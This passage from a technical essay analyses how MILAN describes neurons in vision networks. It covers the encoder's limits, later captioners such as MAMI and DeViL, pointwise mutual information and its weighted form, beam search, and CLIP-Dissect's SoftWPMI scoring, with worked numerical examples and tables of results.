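The size of the region also affects the vector. The published formula sums values without dividing by the mask's area, so doubling the area of a uniform region doubles the vector's entries. A weak feature over a large area can then look the same as a strong feature over a small one. The captioner might learn to use size as a clue, since some neurons fire on whole backgrounds and others on small details, but it has to separate size from content by itself.

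The captioning model also receives information from outside the mask, because MILAN applies the mask only after the ResNet has processed the whole image. For a 224 × 224 pixel photograph, the last stage of a ResNet101 has only 7 × 7 positions, and the value at each one depends on a large part of the photograph. The features at a patch of grass can therefore reflect a sheep standing beside it.

This is partly deliberate, since Hernandez and colleagues wanted the features to represent mainly, but not only, the highlighted regions. For the grass neuron, the animals near the grass may lie entirely outside the mask. If the encoder had received only the pixels inside the mask, the captioner could have described the region as grass but would have had little basis for adding "around animals". The drawback is that MILAN sometimes describes the surroundings instead of the region itself.

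Each position in the 7 × 7 grid covers a square 32 pixels wide, but a neuron in an early layer may fire on spots only a few pixels across. When the mask is resized, these spots either shrink to a small fraction of one position or vanish. The shallower stages keep more of them, and the features at those stages represent colours and edges. Early neurons usually respond to colours and edges, so losing the spots from the 7 × 7 grid may do little harm.

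The captioner also depends on what an ImageNet classifier has learned to distinguish. *DeViL* compared several encoders on a picture containing the written word "pizza". Features from CLIP, which was trained on images paired with text, were enough to identify the word, but features from a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet were not. MILAN's ResNet101 was also trained on ImageNet, so the captioner can probably recognise that a region contains lettering but not read it. If a neuron fired only on the word "truck", MILAN would be more likely to describe it as "text".

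### Later captioners trained on the same descriptions

Fauzulhaq and colleagues tried to improve MILAN by changing its attention mechanism. Their version, MAMI, keeps the additive attention and adds two other kinds. Luong attention multiplies the hidden state and the image vector through a single learned matrix instead of adding them. Self-attention, which is central to transformers, compares the items in a list with one another. MAMI sums the results of all three and passes the total to the decoder.

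They used only about half of MILANNOTATIONS, the part covering the three networks trained on Places365, because they couldn't get access to the ImageNet images that the dataset uses and considered the whole of ImageNet too large to download. They also had to change the batch size and learning rate to fit their hardware, and they made their own split of training and test neurons because they couldn't find the original. To keep the comparison fair, they retrained the additive baseline under the same conditions. The table shows each version's BERTScore F1 against human captions, next to the figures Hernandez and colleagues published.

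| Neurons from | Published MILAN | Additive, retrained | Luong | Self-attention | MAMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | .47 | .4026 | .4373 | .4100 | .4145 |
| ResNet152 | .28 | .3107 | .3521 | .3607 | .3498 |
| BigGAN | .52 | .5308 | .5458 | .5334 | .5328 |
| All three | – | .4733 | .4784 | .4712 | .4811 |

MAMI comes first on the combined data, scoring .4811 compared with .4733 for the retrained baseline. It also beats that baseline on each of the three networks, but doesn't come first on any of them. Fauzulhaq and colleagues suggest that the more complex mechanism needs a larger and more varied dataset to show its advantage.

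The difference of .0078 is much smaller than the other differences in the table. The retrained baseline has the same kind of attention as the published one, yet it scores .067 lower on AlexNet and .031 higher on ResNet152. These gaps must come from the new split, the changed settings or chance. Fauzulhaq and colleagues report only one result for each version and no error bars, so a second run with a different random seed might reverse the order.

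They also give scores for the versions of the networks saved when BLEU on the held-out data was highest. MAMI leads again, by a wider margin (.4870 compared with .4685 for the baseline). This is some support for a real advantage, but saving the network at a different point also changed individual scores by about .005, which is most of the original gap. A higher score on this benchmark also does not necessarily mean a better description, because the constant label "depictions" ranked first in Bai and colleagues' test.

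The paper's title promises better captions for "long sequences", but the evidence for this is weaker still. The longest human captions in the three sets have 21, 47 and 39 words, but the average caption has only 4 or 5. In the examples that Fauzulhaq and colleagues print, MAMI's descriptions are only three to five words long, though they are a little more complete than the baseline's ("towers and mountains" instead of "towers").

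*DeViL*, published a few months before MAMI, made a larger change. It replaces the LSTM with OPT-125M, a small general language model whose weights stay frozen. A separate transformer learns to convert image features into ten vectors that prompt the language model. DeViL also pools the 15 exemplars before it writes anything, so it can't shift its attention from one image to another between words. Trained on MILANNOTATIONS, DeViL scored .384 with a ResNet101 encoder like MILAN's and .382 with a CLIP encoder, compared with .362 for the published MILAN figures. These scores are BERTScores averaged over 13 combinations of training and test neurons.

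The gain of .022 is more convincing than MAMI's because DeViL does better in ten of the 13 combinations and worse in only one. But it isn't large, and nearly a third of it comes from the ResNet152 trained on Places365, where the score rises from .28 to .37. Every version that Fauzulhaq and colleagues trained also beat .28 on that network, including the additive baseline. The published captioner may have trained badly there, which would fit the instability that Hernandez and colleagues reported for single networks.

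DeViL's results also suggest that neither the encoder nor word-by-word attention over the exemplars limits the score. Changing the encoder to CLIP made almost no difference, and dropping the attention did not visibly lower the score, though the stronger language model could have made up for it. The human captions may be the limit instead, because they differ so much from one another that even an excellent description can score badly.

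No one seems to have published a retrained version of MILAN's captioner, and researchers have increasingly used general models without training them on neuron descriptions. Bai and colleagues present this as an advantage of their method, because anyone can substitute a more capable model when one becomes available. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) generates candidate labels by prompting InternVL3 and InternVL3.5, general models for images and text, in sizes from 8 to 38 billion parameters. It also tests whether adding contrastive examples to the prompt improves the labels. These are presumably images that resemble the exemplars but don't activate the neuron, which for the grass neuron would be images of grass without animals. MILAN's captioner has no input for such images.

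## Pointwise mutual information as the test of a good description

MILAN could label neurons with the captioner alone, without the prior, by outputting the description with the highest p(d|E). Hernandez and colleagues decided against this because the most probable caption is often accurate but too general, like "text" for the AlexNet unit that responds to text on screens. In MIT News' *Demystifying machine-learning systems*, Hernandez explains that an image classifier has many neurons that detect dogs, so "dog" may be an accurate description of each without being very informative. He would prefer a description like "the left side of ears on German shepherds".

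Ordinary captioning models have this problem too. In *Towards Unique and Informative Captioning of Images*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020) show sixteen quite different tennis photographs that one model gave the same caption, "A man holding a tennis racket on a tennis court". They also tested whether such models favour common captions even when they are false, by pairing the five most frequent captions in the training data, such as "a man riding a wave on top of a surfboard", with photographs that lacked at least one of the objects mentioned. For 73% of the photographs, the model gave one of these false captions a higher probability than one of the captions people had written for that photograph. The test is lenient, because a false caption only has to beat the least probable of five human captions, but a false caption should rarely beat any of them.

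Wang and colleagues suggest that p(d|E) reflects both whether something is in the image and how often people mention it in captions. MILAN's score is meant to remove the second influence.

### The definition

The pointwise mutual information (PMI) between a description d and an exemplar set E is

PMI(d; E) = log [p(d, E) / (p(d) p(E))] = log p(d|E) − log p(d).

The first form compares how often d and E occur together with how often they would if they were independent. The second form follows because p(d, E) = p(d|E) p(E). PMI is positive if seeing the exemplars makes the description more likely, zero if it makes no difference, and negative if it makes the description less likely. MILAN's label for a neuron is, in principle, the description with the highest PMI.

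Mutual information is the average of PMI over all pairs of descriptions and exemplar sets, weighted by how often each pair occurs. It measures how much descriptions reveal about neurons in general, so it can't rank two descriptions of the same neuron. The literature often uses "mutual information" for PMI too, as MILAN's full name does.

Here is an example with made-up numbers. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common exemplar sets. Twenty of them show text, and in two of those twenty the text is on screens. For the 18 other text sets, people write "text" half the time. For the two screen sets, they write "text" with a probability of 0.4 and "text on screens" with a probability of 0.1. Nobody uses either phrase for anything else. The overall probability of "text" is then

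(18 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.4) / 1,000 = 0.0098,

and that of "text on screens" is (2 × 0.1) / 1,000 = 0.0002. For one of the screen sets, this gives:

| Description | Probability for this set | Probability for any set | Ratio | PMI (natural log) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "text" | 0.4 | 0.0098 | 41 | 3.71 |
| "text on screens" | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 500 | 6.21 |

People are four times as likely to write "text", but "text on screens" has the higher PMI.

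### The description as a clue

Bayes' rule gives a more intuitive reading of the score. It states that

p(E|d) = p(d|E) p(E) / p(d),

and taking logarithms gives

log p(E|d) = PMI(d; E) + log p(E).

When MILAN labels a neuron, the exemplar set E is fixed, so log p(E) is the same for every candidate description. The description with the highest PMI is therefore the one with the highest p(E|d), meaning the one that makes the exemplars least surprising.

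This is like a guessing game in which one player describes an exemplar set and the other has to pick it out of the 1,000. The second player has a 4% chance of picking the right set after hearing "text" (0.4 / 9.8), and a 50% chance after hearing "text on screens", because only two sets fit that description.

*Generation and Comprehension of Unambiguous Object Descriptions* (Mao, Huang et al., 2015) applied this idea to objects in photographs. Its system must describe an object so that a listener can pick it out from the others in the same picture. If several men wear blue, "the man wearing blue" fails, but "the man who is touching his head" may succeed. The network is trained to make a description probable for the right region and improbable for the other regions. MILAN's captioner is instead trained to imitate human captions, and the comparison with other neurons comes in only when MILAN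 subtracts the log prior.

Bayes' rule also removes the need to estimate p(E|d) directly, which would require a model that assigns probabilities to sets of images. Such a model is much harder to build than one that assigns probabilities to short phrases.

### Earlier uses in dialogue and captioning

The idea is much older than MILAN. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trace it to speech recognition research from 1986. They applied it to chatbots, which tended to answer "I don't know" to almost anything. When asked its name, one of their models, trained on film subtitles, gave this answer a higher score than any actual name. Four stock phrases, including "I don't know" and "Oh my god", made up 32% of its responses.

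Li and colleagues kept the model but changed how they chose its responses. In one version they subtracted a multiple of the response's log probability under a language model, the same form of score that MILAN uses. In another, because messages and responses are both text, they could train a second model to predict the message from the response, which corresponds to p(E|d). On the subtitles, the subtraction more than tripled the variety of words, and BLEU, measured against the real next line, rose from 1.28 to 1.74.

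The new responses were less generic but not always more relevant. The new version replied "I'm the only one in the world" to "I'm losing my grip". Crowd workers preferred the version with the second model to the original by a small margin on 1,000 Twitter messages. But Li and colleagues had told them to prefer specific responses, so this doesn't show that people prefer specificity without being told to.

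Wang and colleagues, whom the MILAN paper cites, used the method to make photo captions more distinctive, and believed they were the first to do so. They tested it on three captioning models. Their own score, which rewards uncommon concepts, rose from 23.7 to 25.3 for one model and by less than a point for the other two. All three models also mentioned objects that aren't in the picture less often, with that measure falling from 8.7 to 7.8 for the first. BLEU fell slightly.

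The drop in invented objects suggests a reason to subtract the prior that is separate from specificity. Subtracting it may also correct a captioner that relies too much on common phrases. The two reasons are easy to confuse because both lead to the same formula. If the captioner reproduced human behaviour perfectly, only the argument for specificity would remain.

### Does the argument for specificity hold?

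The case for choosing descriptions by PMI rests on three assumptions:

1. Specific descriptions of neurons are more useful than general ones.
2. The more often people use a description for neurons in general, the less specific it is.
3. MILAN's two networks estimate the probabilities well enough for their ratio to mean something.

Specific descriptions are more useful if they are true, since "text on screens" includes all the information in "text" and adds to it. But some neurons really are general. Suppose a neuron responds to all kinds of text and its exemplars include signs, books and screens. In the example above, "text" has a probability of 0.5 for this neuron and a ratio of 51. "Text on screens" is so rare overall that it needs a probability of only about 1% to get a higher ratio, so MILAN could choose it even when the captioner assigns it a very low probability. MILAN reduces this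 risk by giving the prior less weight than it has in the definition of PMI.

A description can also fit the exemplars but be too narrow for the neuron. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) labels neurons using CLIP and a list of words. Its labels fitted images from the top 0.1% of activations quite well, but many images from the top 1% and 5% were only loosely related to the labels. Colour labels fitted these lower-ranked images better than object labels did. If a researcher uses 50,000 probing images, MILAN's 15 exemplars are the top 0.03%. PMI depends on the neuron only through these exemplars, so it can't show that the neuron also responds to other things.

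Oikarinen and Weng's method, which also uses a form of PMI, labelled a unit in the first layer of a ResNet152 "zebra", although the unit probably detects stripes. They attribute the error to the method's difficulty in separating a concept from objects that often appear with it. Penalising common descriptions wouldn't help here, because "zebra" is more specific than "stripes".

The link between frequency and specificity also needs a closer look, because a phrase can be rare without meaning anything specific. "Automobiles" is presumably rarer than "cars" in people's captions, but it describes the same neurons. This might seem to be a serious flaw in PMI, but with exact probabilities it largely cancels out. Suppose a description fits a fraction q of all exemplar sets, and people write it with the same probability c whenever it fits. Then p(d|E) = c and p(d) = cq, so

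PMI = log (c / cq) = −log q.

The popularity of the wording, c, drops out, leaving only the share of neurons that the description fits. "Cars" and "automobiles" would therefore have the same PMI. A phrase gets a higher PMI if it fits fewer neurons, but not if people simply use it less often.

In practice the cancellation can fail. In one example from Wang and colleagues, their method changed a "group" of giraffes to a "herd", which adds almost nothing. The language model used there relied mostly on the frequencies of separate words. "Herd" is a natural word for giraffes, but it is probably much rarer than "group" across all captions, so the model treated an ordinary phrase as surprising. MILAN's prior takes the preceding words into account and should make this mistake less often, but it was trained only on short captions. Li and colleagues had a related problem when they added a technique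 to make responses more varied. It changed the wording more than the meaning, for example by producing "I haven't a clue" as well as "I don't know".

PMI also depends on the quality of the two networks' estimates. It is most sensitive to errors in small probabilities, and specific descriptions have the smallest ones. If the prior overestimated the probability of "text on screens" by a factor of ten, the phrase's PMI would fall by 2.3, which is nearly its whole lead over "text". If the prior underestimated the probability as 0.00005 instead of 0.0002, the ratio would be 2,000. Multiplying by p(E), which is 1/1,000, would then give a p(E|d) of 2, above the maximum possible probability of 1. The equivalence between PMI and p(E|d) therefore does not hold when the separately trained prior differs from the captioner's average.

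Hernandez and colleagues tested the effect of the prior by comparing MILAN's choices with the captioner's most probable descriptions. They trained on all but one of the seed networks and used BERTScore to measure agreement with the human captions for the remaining network.

| Held-out network | Most probable description | Chosen by PMI |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | .34 | .38 |
| AlexNet, Places365 | .31 | .37 |
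| ResNet152, ImageNet | .27 | .35 |
| ResNet152, Places365 | .30 | .31 |

PMI does better on all four networks, though the difference is negligible on the last one. This is good evidence that subtracting the prior helps, but weak evidence that it helps by making descriptions more specific. The descriptions are scored against human captions, many of which Hernandez and colleagues consider too generic. If people wrote "text", then "text on screens" scores no higher for being more precise. The improvement may come mainly from correcting a captioner that overuses common phrases, as in the experiments of Wang and colleagues.

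MILAN's descriptions are plainer than the human ones. Across all of Hernandez and colleagues' tests on held-out neurons, they average 2.7 words, compared with 4.5 for people. MILAN used only 1,002 distinct words in 51,585 descriptions, whereas people used 4,597 in a similar number of captions. Oikarinen and Weng judged many of MILAN's labels too generic, such as "vehicles" for a unit that responds to buses. They were promoting a rival method and made these judgements themselves, but MIT News also reports that some of MILAN's descriptions are still too vague. PMI may well make the descriptions more specific than the captioner's first choices, but they are still much less specific than "German shepherd's ear".

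### Distinctive compared with what?

MILAN's p(d) comes from captions of neurons in the seven seed networks, so MILAN compares each neuron it describes with those neurons. Hernandez and colleagues write instead that a description should capture what is specific about a neuron "relative to other neurons in the same model". The difference should matter little when the new network resembles the seed networks.

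It could matter a great deal in a network that does something unusual. Imagine one in which every neuron responds to some part of dogs' ears, and a tenth of the neurons respond to the left side. Suppose that in the seed networks, "dog ears" fits 0.5% of neurons and "the left side of things" fits 5%. If popularity cancels out as above, the ratio for each description is 1/q:

| Description | Compared with the seed networks | Compared with the same network |
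|---|---|---|
| "dog ears" | 200 | 1 |
| "the left side of things" | 20 | 10 |

"Dog ears" is the better description of a left-side neuron when the seed networks are the standard. MILAN could correctly give every neuron in the network this label, but the labels would then be useless for telling the neurons apart. Within the network, "dog ears" has a PMI of zero because every neuron responds to dog ears.

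"The left side of dog ears" would score at least as high as either description by both standards. But MILAN can select it only if the captioner assigns it a reasonably high probability, and the captioner was trained on descriptions that people wrote for one neuron at a time. Those people didn't know what the network's other neurons responded to, so they had little reason to mention the left side.

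To collect their data, Mao and colleagues instead chose photographs with two to four objects of the same type and asked workers for a description that would fit only one of them. A second worker then had to click on the described object, and if they clicked on the wrong place, a new worker wrote another description. The descriptions average 8.4 words. A similar procedure for neurons could show workers several similar exemplar sets and ask for a description of just one. *Modeling Context in Referring Expressions* (2016) goes further by generating the descriptions of similar objects in a picture together, so that if one is "the red ball", another might be "the blue ball". MILAN labels each neuron separately, so it can give many neurons the same label.

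CLIP-Dissect comes closer to the comparison that Hernandez and colleagues describe. Oikarinen and Weng compute the prior for a concept t by averaging over the neurons in the layer they are labelling:

p(t) ≈ (1/n) Σⱼ p(t|Bⱼ),

where n is the number of neurons and Bⱼ is the set of images that activate neuron j most. In the dog-ear network, "dog ears" would be about as probable for the average neuron as for any single one, so it would have a PMI near zero. The average is cheap to compute because the candidates come from a fixed list, typically the 20,000 most common English words, and CLIP scores every word for every image only once.

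Oikarinen and Weng tested their scoring methods on the output neurons of a ResNet50, where the correct description of each neuron is its class name. The best version of PMI, which lets images belong to a neuron's set to different degrees, picked the correct name out of 1,000 for 77% of neurons on average across four sets of probing images. Ordinary PMI was correct for 61%, less than the 68% for a method that only compares how the neuron and CLIP rank the images. The test didn't include PMI without the prior, so it doesn't show how much the comparison with other neurons contributes.

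Comparing a neuron with others in the same layer also has a disadvantage, because its label then depends on its neighbours and an identical neuron in another network could get a different label. That would be a problem for a researcher who wants to count the dog neurons in two networks, and MILAN's fixed prior avoids it. The comparison within the network is more useful for a researcher who wants to find the one neuron in a network that responds to German shepherds' ears.

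## The weighted score and the search for a description

Hernandez and colleagues found that generating descriptions directly from PMI tends to produce disfluent phrases. They therefore gave the prior only a fifth of its full weight and limited the search to a shortlist of descriptions to which the captioner assigns high probability.

### Why pure PMI favours broken phrases

Hernandez and colleagues' explanation is that subtracting log p(d) discourages common function words such as "the". This is easier to see one word at a time. Both networks compute the probability of a description word by word, so PMI is a sum with one term per word:

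PMI(d; E) = Σₜ [log p(wordₜ | earlier words, E) − log p(wordₜ | earlier words)].

A term is large if the images make the word much more likely. "Screens" can have a large term, but "of" after "the edges" is about equally likely with or without the images, so its term is close to zero.

Leaving out such a word also barely lowers the PMI score. Suppose both networks give "objects" a probability of 0.001 directly after "edges", because people nearly always write "of" in between. The captioner alone would give "edges objects" a very low score, but in PMI the two logarithms cancel.

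Exact PMI would therefore neither raise nor lower a phrase's score for being grammatical. The bias toward garbled phrases probably comes from errors in the two networks. Both learned from human captions, so their estimates for garbled phrases are unreliable. Garbled phrases also far outnumber fluent ones, so a search for the highest PMI will tend to find some whose probability the prior happens to underestimate.

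Li and colleagues had the same problem with chatbots. They call the subtracted term an "anti-language model" because it penalises fluent responses as well as generic ones. A weight below 1 should in theory prevent ungrammatical responses, but their model still chose some. The errors mostly appeared late in long sentences, so Li and colleagues applied the penalty only to the first few words. MILAN applies it to the whole description, which is less risky because its descriptions are short.

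### Weighted PMI

MILAN's actual score is

wPMI(d; E) = log p(d|E) − λ log p(d),

with λ = 0.2 in all of Hernandez and colleagues' experiments. At λ = 0 this is ordinary captioning, and at λ = 1 it is PMI.

When λ is below 1, the score again penalizes ungrammatical descriptions. If the images make no difference to a word, both networks give it the same probability p, and its term is (1 − λ) log p. At λ = 0.2, "objects" after "edges" adds 0.8 × log 0.001 = −5.5 to the score, compared with −6.9 under the captioner alone and 0 under PMI.

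Bayes' rule shows what the values in between mean. It gives

log p(d) = log p(d|E) + log p(E) − log p(E|d),

and substituting this into the score gives

wPMI(d; E) = (1 − λ) log p(d|E) + λ log p(E|d) − λ log p(E).

The last term is the same for every description of a given neuron, so it can't affect the ranking. The other two terms measure how likely a person is to write the description and how well the description identifies the exemplars. At λ = 0.2, MILAN gives them weights of 80% and 20%.

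As with PMI, the two forms are equivalent only if the separately trained networks are consistent with each other. When Li and colleagues tried both on Twitter conversations, BLEU rose from 4.31 to 4.86 when they subtracted the language model's log probability, and to 5.22 when they used a second model for p(E|d). On film subtitles, subtraction did better, scoring 1.74 to the second model's 1.44. They also searched for responses differently in the two versions, so the networks' inconsistency may not be the only reason the scores differ.

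Hernandez and colleagues took the idea of a weight from Wang and colleagues, but don't report results for other values or explain why they chose 0.2. For each of their three photo-captioning models, Wang and colleagues tried weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and kept the weight with the best average over six measures of caption quality. With an LSTM as the prior, the best weights were 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. With a simpler prior that only counts how often each word occurs, they were 0.3, 1.0 and 0.4.

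This difference fits the explanation above. A prior based on word counts gives a jumbled sentence the same probability as a fluent one with the same words, so subtracting it doesn't favor jumbled sentences, and the prior can have a larger weight. It also raised Wang and colleagues' own score for distinctive captions more than the LSTM did for all three models (by 1.35, 0.86 and 0.42 points, compared with 0.76, 0.05 and 0.08). MILAN's prior is an LSTM, so a simpler prior might have made its descriptions more distinctive. But subtracting a prior based on word counts also favors rare synonyms, such as "herd" for "group", so some of the extra gain may be superficial.

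### An example with three descriptions

The following invented numbers describe a neuron that responds to text on screens. The third candidate is a garbled phrase that people would almost never write.

| Description | p(d\|E) | p(d) | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.2 | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "text" | 0.20 | 0.02 | **−1.61** | −0.83 | 2.30 |
| "text on screens" | 0.09 | 0.0002 | −2.41 | **−0.70** | 6.11 |
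| "screens glow text" | 0.001 | 0.0000001 | −6.91 | −3.68 | **9.21** |

Plain captioning chooses "text", weighted PMI chooses "text on screens", and pure PMI chooses the garbled phrase. "Text on screens" scores highest for any λ between about 0.17 and 0.59.

These limits arise because a description that is k times rarer than another under the prior can be up to k^λ times less probable under the captioner and still win. "Text on screens" is 100 times rarer than "text", so with λ = 0.2 it can be up to about 2.5 times less probable under the captioner. It is 2.2 times less probable, so it wins narrowly.

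At λ = 0.2, the prior has quite a weak influence. For a description that is 10,000 times rarer than another to score as high, it can be at most 6.3 times less probable under the captioner. In the earlier example with 1,000 exemplar sets, people were four times as likely to write "text" as "text on screens", and "text" was 49 times as common overall. "Text on screens" had a much higher PMI, but it would score higher than "text" only if λ were above 0.36, so MILAN would choose "text". This may be one reason many of MILAN's descriptions are still generic.

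The low weight also favours short descriptions. Ignoring the probability of stopping, an extra word raises the score only if its probability under the captioner exceeds its prior probability raised to the power λ. For a word with a prior probability of 1%, the captioner's probability must exceed about 40% at λ = 0.2, but only 1% at λ = 1. The higher threshold probably helps explain why MILAN's descriptions are shorter than human ones.

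MILAN's descriptions still contain function words. Prepositions make up 11.1% of the words in its descriptions of held-out neurons, which is within the range for human captions of neurons in convolutional networks.

### Searching for candidates

MILAN can't score every possible description. With a vocabulary of about 4,600 words, there are roughly 10^55 sequences of 15 words, the maximum length. Hernandez and colleagues use beam search to find a small set of candidates:

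1. Start with the 50 most probable first words under the captioner.
2. Extend each of the 50 phrases with every word in the vocabulary, or end it. This gives about 230,000 possibilities.
3. Keep the 50 most probable under the captioner and discard the rest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the search ends, after at most 15 steps.
5. Compute the weighted PMI of all 50 phrases in the final beam and output the one with the highest score.

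The search doesn't use the prior until step 5. This makes the output more fluent, because the captioner usually gives a garbled phrase with a high PMI too low a probability to reach the final beam. Wang and colleagues used the same procedure with a beam of 10.

The disadvantage is that the search can't select a description outside the final beam, however high its score. Suppose the captioner gives "text" a probability of 0.5 as the first word, "signs" 0.2 and "screens" 0.05. With a beam of two, the search keeps "text" and "signs" and drops "screens". It can then no longer find "screens with text", even if the captioner would have given the last two words probabilities close to 1.

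A beam of 50 is much safer. If the search ranks phrases by their plain probability and keeps finished phrases in the beam, it can't miss any description with a probability above 2% under the captioner. The candidate phrases at any step are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities add up to at most 1, and fewer than 50 of them can exceed 2%. The beginning of a description is at least as probable as the whole, so a description above 2% stays in the beam at every step. "Text on screens", at 9%, is certain to reach the final beam, but "screens glow text", at 0.1%, might be dropped.

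When the captioner is confident, the descriptions it misses hardly matter. A description with a probability of 0.1% is 90 times less probable than "text on screens". Because the prior's weight λ is only 0.2, that description would have to be 90⁵ (nearly six billion) times rarer than "text on screens" under the prior to score higher.

For unusual neurons, however, the captioner may spread its probability over hundreds of phrases without giving any of them more than about 1%. Suppose "objects" is the most probable phrase, at 1%, and an accurate description has 0.2% and falls outside the beam. The accurate description is only five times less probable, so it would score higher if it were more than 5⁵ = 3,125 times rarer than "objects" under the prior. A specific description could easily be that rare. MILAN would then output a vaguer description even though the accurate one scores higher.

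A larger beam would help in such cases, but only if its candidate descriptions differed in meaning. Li and colleagues, who used a beam of 200, point out that this kind of reranking depends on a varied list of candidates. MILAN's beam of 50 could fill up with variants such as "text on a screen" and "text on the screen".

A larger beam wouldn't help if the captioner doesn't recognise what is in the images. One neuron in Hernandez and colleagues' paper responds to dog faces and cupcakes, but MILAN's description leaves out the cupcakes. The paper doesn't list the candidates that MILAN rejected, so the full description may have been missing from the beam or may have scored lower than a shorter one.

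The final beam can also contain unfinished phrases. MILAN described one DINO unit as "Sewer cover, text on a sign, text on a sign, text on". If commas count as words, this is 15 words long, so the search probably cut it off at the length limit. Weighted PMI may favor this repetition. Once the captioner starts repeating a phrase, it might give the next word a probability of 0.9 while the prior gives it 0.3. Since 0.3^0.2 is 0.79, which is less than 0.9, each repeated word would raise the score.

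### What reranking adds

In the test of the prior described earlier, Hernandez and colleagues compared λ = 0 with λ = 0.2. Reranking with λ = 0.2 improved agreement with human captions on all four held-out networks, but the test doesn't show whether 0.2 is the best weight or how much worse pure PMI would be.

Reranking's share of MILAN's lead over Network Dissection, an older method, varies by network. On the AlexNet trained on ImageNet, Network Dissection's labels score .24, the captioner alone .34 and MILAN .38, so reranking accounts for .04 of MILAN's lead of .14. On the ResNet152 trained on ImageNet, the scores are .25, .27 and .35, so reranking accounts for .08 of a lead of .10. On both networks trained on Places365, the captioner contributes more.

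Similarity to human captions is weak evidence that MILAN's descriptions are specific, because BERTScore's F1 is symmetric. MILAN gets the same score for writing "text on screens" where a person wrote "text" as for writing "text" where a person wrote "text on screens".

The gains could also come from longer descriptions. The score penalises extra words less at λ = 0.2 than at λ = 0, so reranking probably makes descriptions longer. Human captions are longer than MILAN's, so a longer description may match more of the words in the human captions even if it is no more distinctive.

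Photo captioning has the same difficulty. SPICE, a widely used measure, breaks a caption into objects, attributes and relations and checks them against those in the image, but it gives common and rare objects equal credit. Wang and colleagues built a program that could detect only ten common things, such as "person", "tree" and "sky", and listed them in a fixed sentence. It scored 0.11 on SPICE, compared with 0.10 for a model trained to write distinctive captions.

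SPICE-U, a proposed alternative to SPICE, also takes into account how many images contain each thing a caption mentions. For a picture of a person, a table and an elephant, "There is a table" and "There is an elephant" both score 0.5 on SPICE, because each correctly names one of the three. On SPICE-U they score 0.51 and 0.67, because elephants appear in fewer images than tables. Naming something rare that isn't in the picture earns no extra credit.

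Reranking made Wang and colleagues' captions more distinctive but, on some measures, slightly less similar to captions written by people. In MILAN, reranking made the descriptions more similar to those written by people, which suggests that it did more there than trade similarity for specificity.

Researchers could test specificity directly by adapting SPICE-U to count how many neurons a description fits instead of how many images contain an object. They could also show people a description and ask them to pick the right exemplar set from several similar ones.

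*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* raises a more basic objection to the BERTScore test. Comparing a description with a "correct" one assumes that every neuron has a single correct description and that researchers can find it. This is doubtful for neurons that respond to several unrelated things or to patterns that are hard to put into words.

### CLIP-Dissect's version of the score

Oikarinen and Weng used weighted PMI in CLIP-Dissect without any human descriptions of neurons. CLIP turns images and text into vectors, and the inner product of an image's vector and a word's vector, s(x, t), is high if they match. CLIP-Dissect converts these values into probabilities over its list of candidate words:

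p(t|x) = exp(a s(x, t)) / Σᵤ exp(a s(x, u)),

where u runs over all the words on the list. A larger a gives more of the probability to the best matches. For the set B of images that activate a neuron most, Oikarinen and Weng define p(t|B) as the probability that t describes every image:

p(t|B) = Πₓ p(t|x).

The prior p(t) is the average of p(t|B) over the neurons in the same layer. The score is log p(t|B) − λ log p(t), as in MILAN. The program can compute this score for every word on the list, so unlike MILAN it doesn't need a beam search.

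Multiplying the probabilities lets one mismatched image sharply lower a description's score. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a neuron's top three images are two dogs and a cushion, and CLIP gives "dog" probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.001 and "object" a probability of 0.1 for each. The product is 0.00025 for "dog" and 0.001 for "object", so the cushion alone puts "object" ahead before the prior is applied. MILAN's captioner doesn't multiply probabilities across images. It learned from descriptions by people who looked at all 15 images together, so it can produce a phrase like "birds and poles" that fits no single image completely.

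It is also hard to know how many images belong in B. One neuron may respond to a concept that appears in hundreds of probing images, and another to a concept that appears in ten. Oikarinen and Weng's second version, SoftWPMI, gives each image a probability q of belonging to the set. With probability q the image counts and contributes p(t|x), and otherwise it contributes 1, which leaves the product unchanged. If the images are independent, the expected product is

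Πₓ [q(x) p(t|x) + 1 − q(x)].

When every q is 0 or 1, this is the ordinary product. In the MILAN experiments, q falls linearly from 0.998 for the image that activates the neuron most to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is 0 for all other images.

The small fall in q from 0.998 to 0.97 greatly changes the effect of a mismatch. An image that doesn't match a word at all multiplies the word's score by 1 − q, which is 0.002 for the top image and 0.03 for the hundredth, so no image can reduce the product to zero, and a mismatch in a lower-ranked image reduces it less. If all three images in the example had a q of 0.97, the product would be about 0.0082 for "dog" and 0.0020 for "object", so "dog" would score higher despite the cushion.

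The table gives results from Oikarinen and Weng's test, described earlier, on the output neurons of an ImageNet-trained ResNet50. It shows how often each scoring method chose the correct class name with each collection of probing images. Rank reorder is the method that compares rankings. Cosine similarity compares a neuron's activations on all the probing images with CLIP's scores for a word.

| Scoring method | CIFAR-100 | Broden | ImageNet | ImageNet and Broden | Average |
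|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 8.5% | 5.7% | 15.9% | 11.4% | 10.4% |
| Rank reorder | 36.3% | 57.5% | 89.8% | 89.9% | 68.4% |
| WPMI | 23.8% | 47.1% | 87.0% | 86.9% | 61.2% |
| SoftWPMI | 46.2% | 70.5% | 95.0% | 95.4% | 76.8% |

SoftWPMI's lead over WPMI is much larger when the probing images come from a different collection than the network's training images. It is 22 percentage points on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, and 23 on Broden, but only 8 on ImageNet. This is expected if graded membership helps with mismatches, because a neuron's top images often don't show its class when the collection has few or no pictures of it. CIFAR-100 has no pictures of dogs, but CLIP-Dissect still chose the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog neurons. It also correctly labelled a neuron for little blue herons from pictures of things like dolphins. People who saw only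 those pictures would have been very unlikely to write "heron", so MILAN probably wouldn't produce it.

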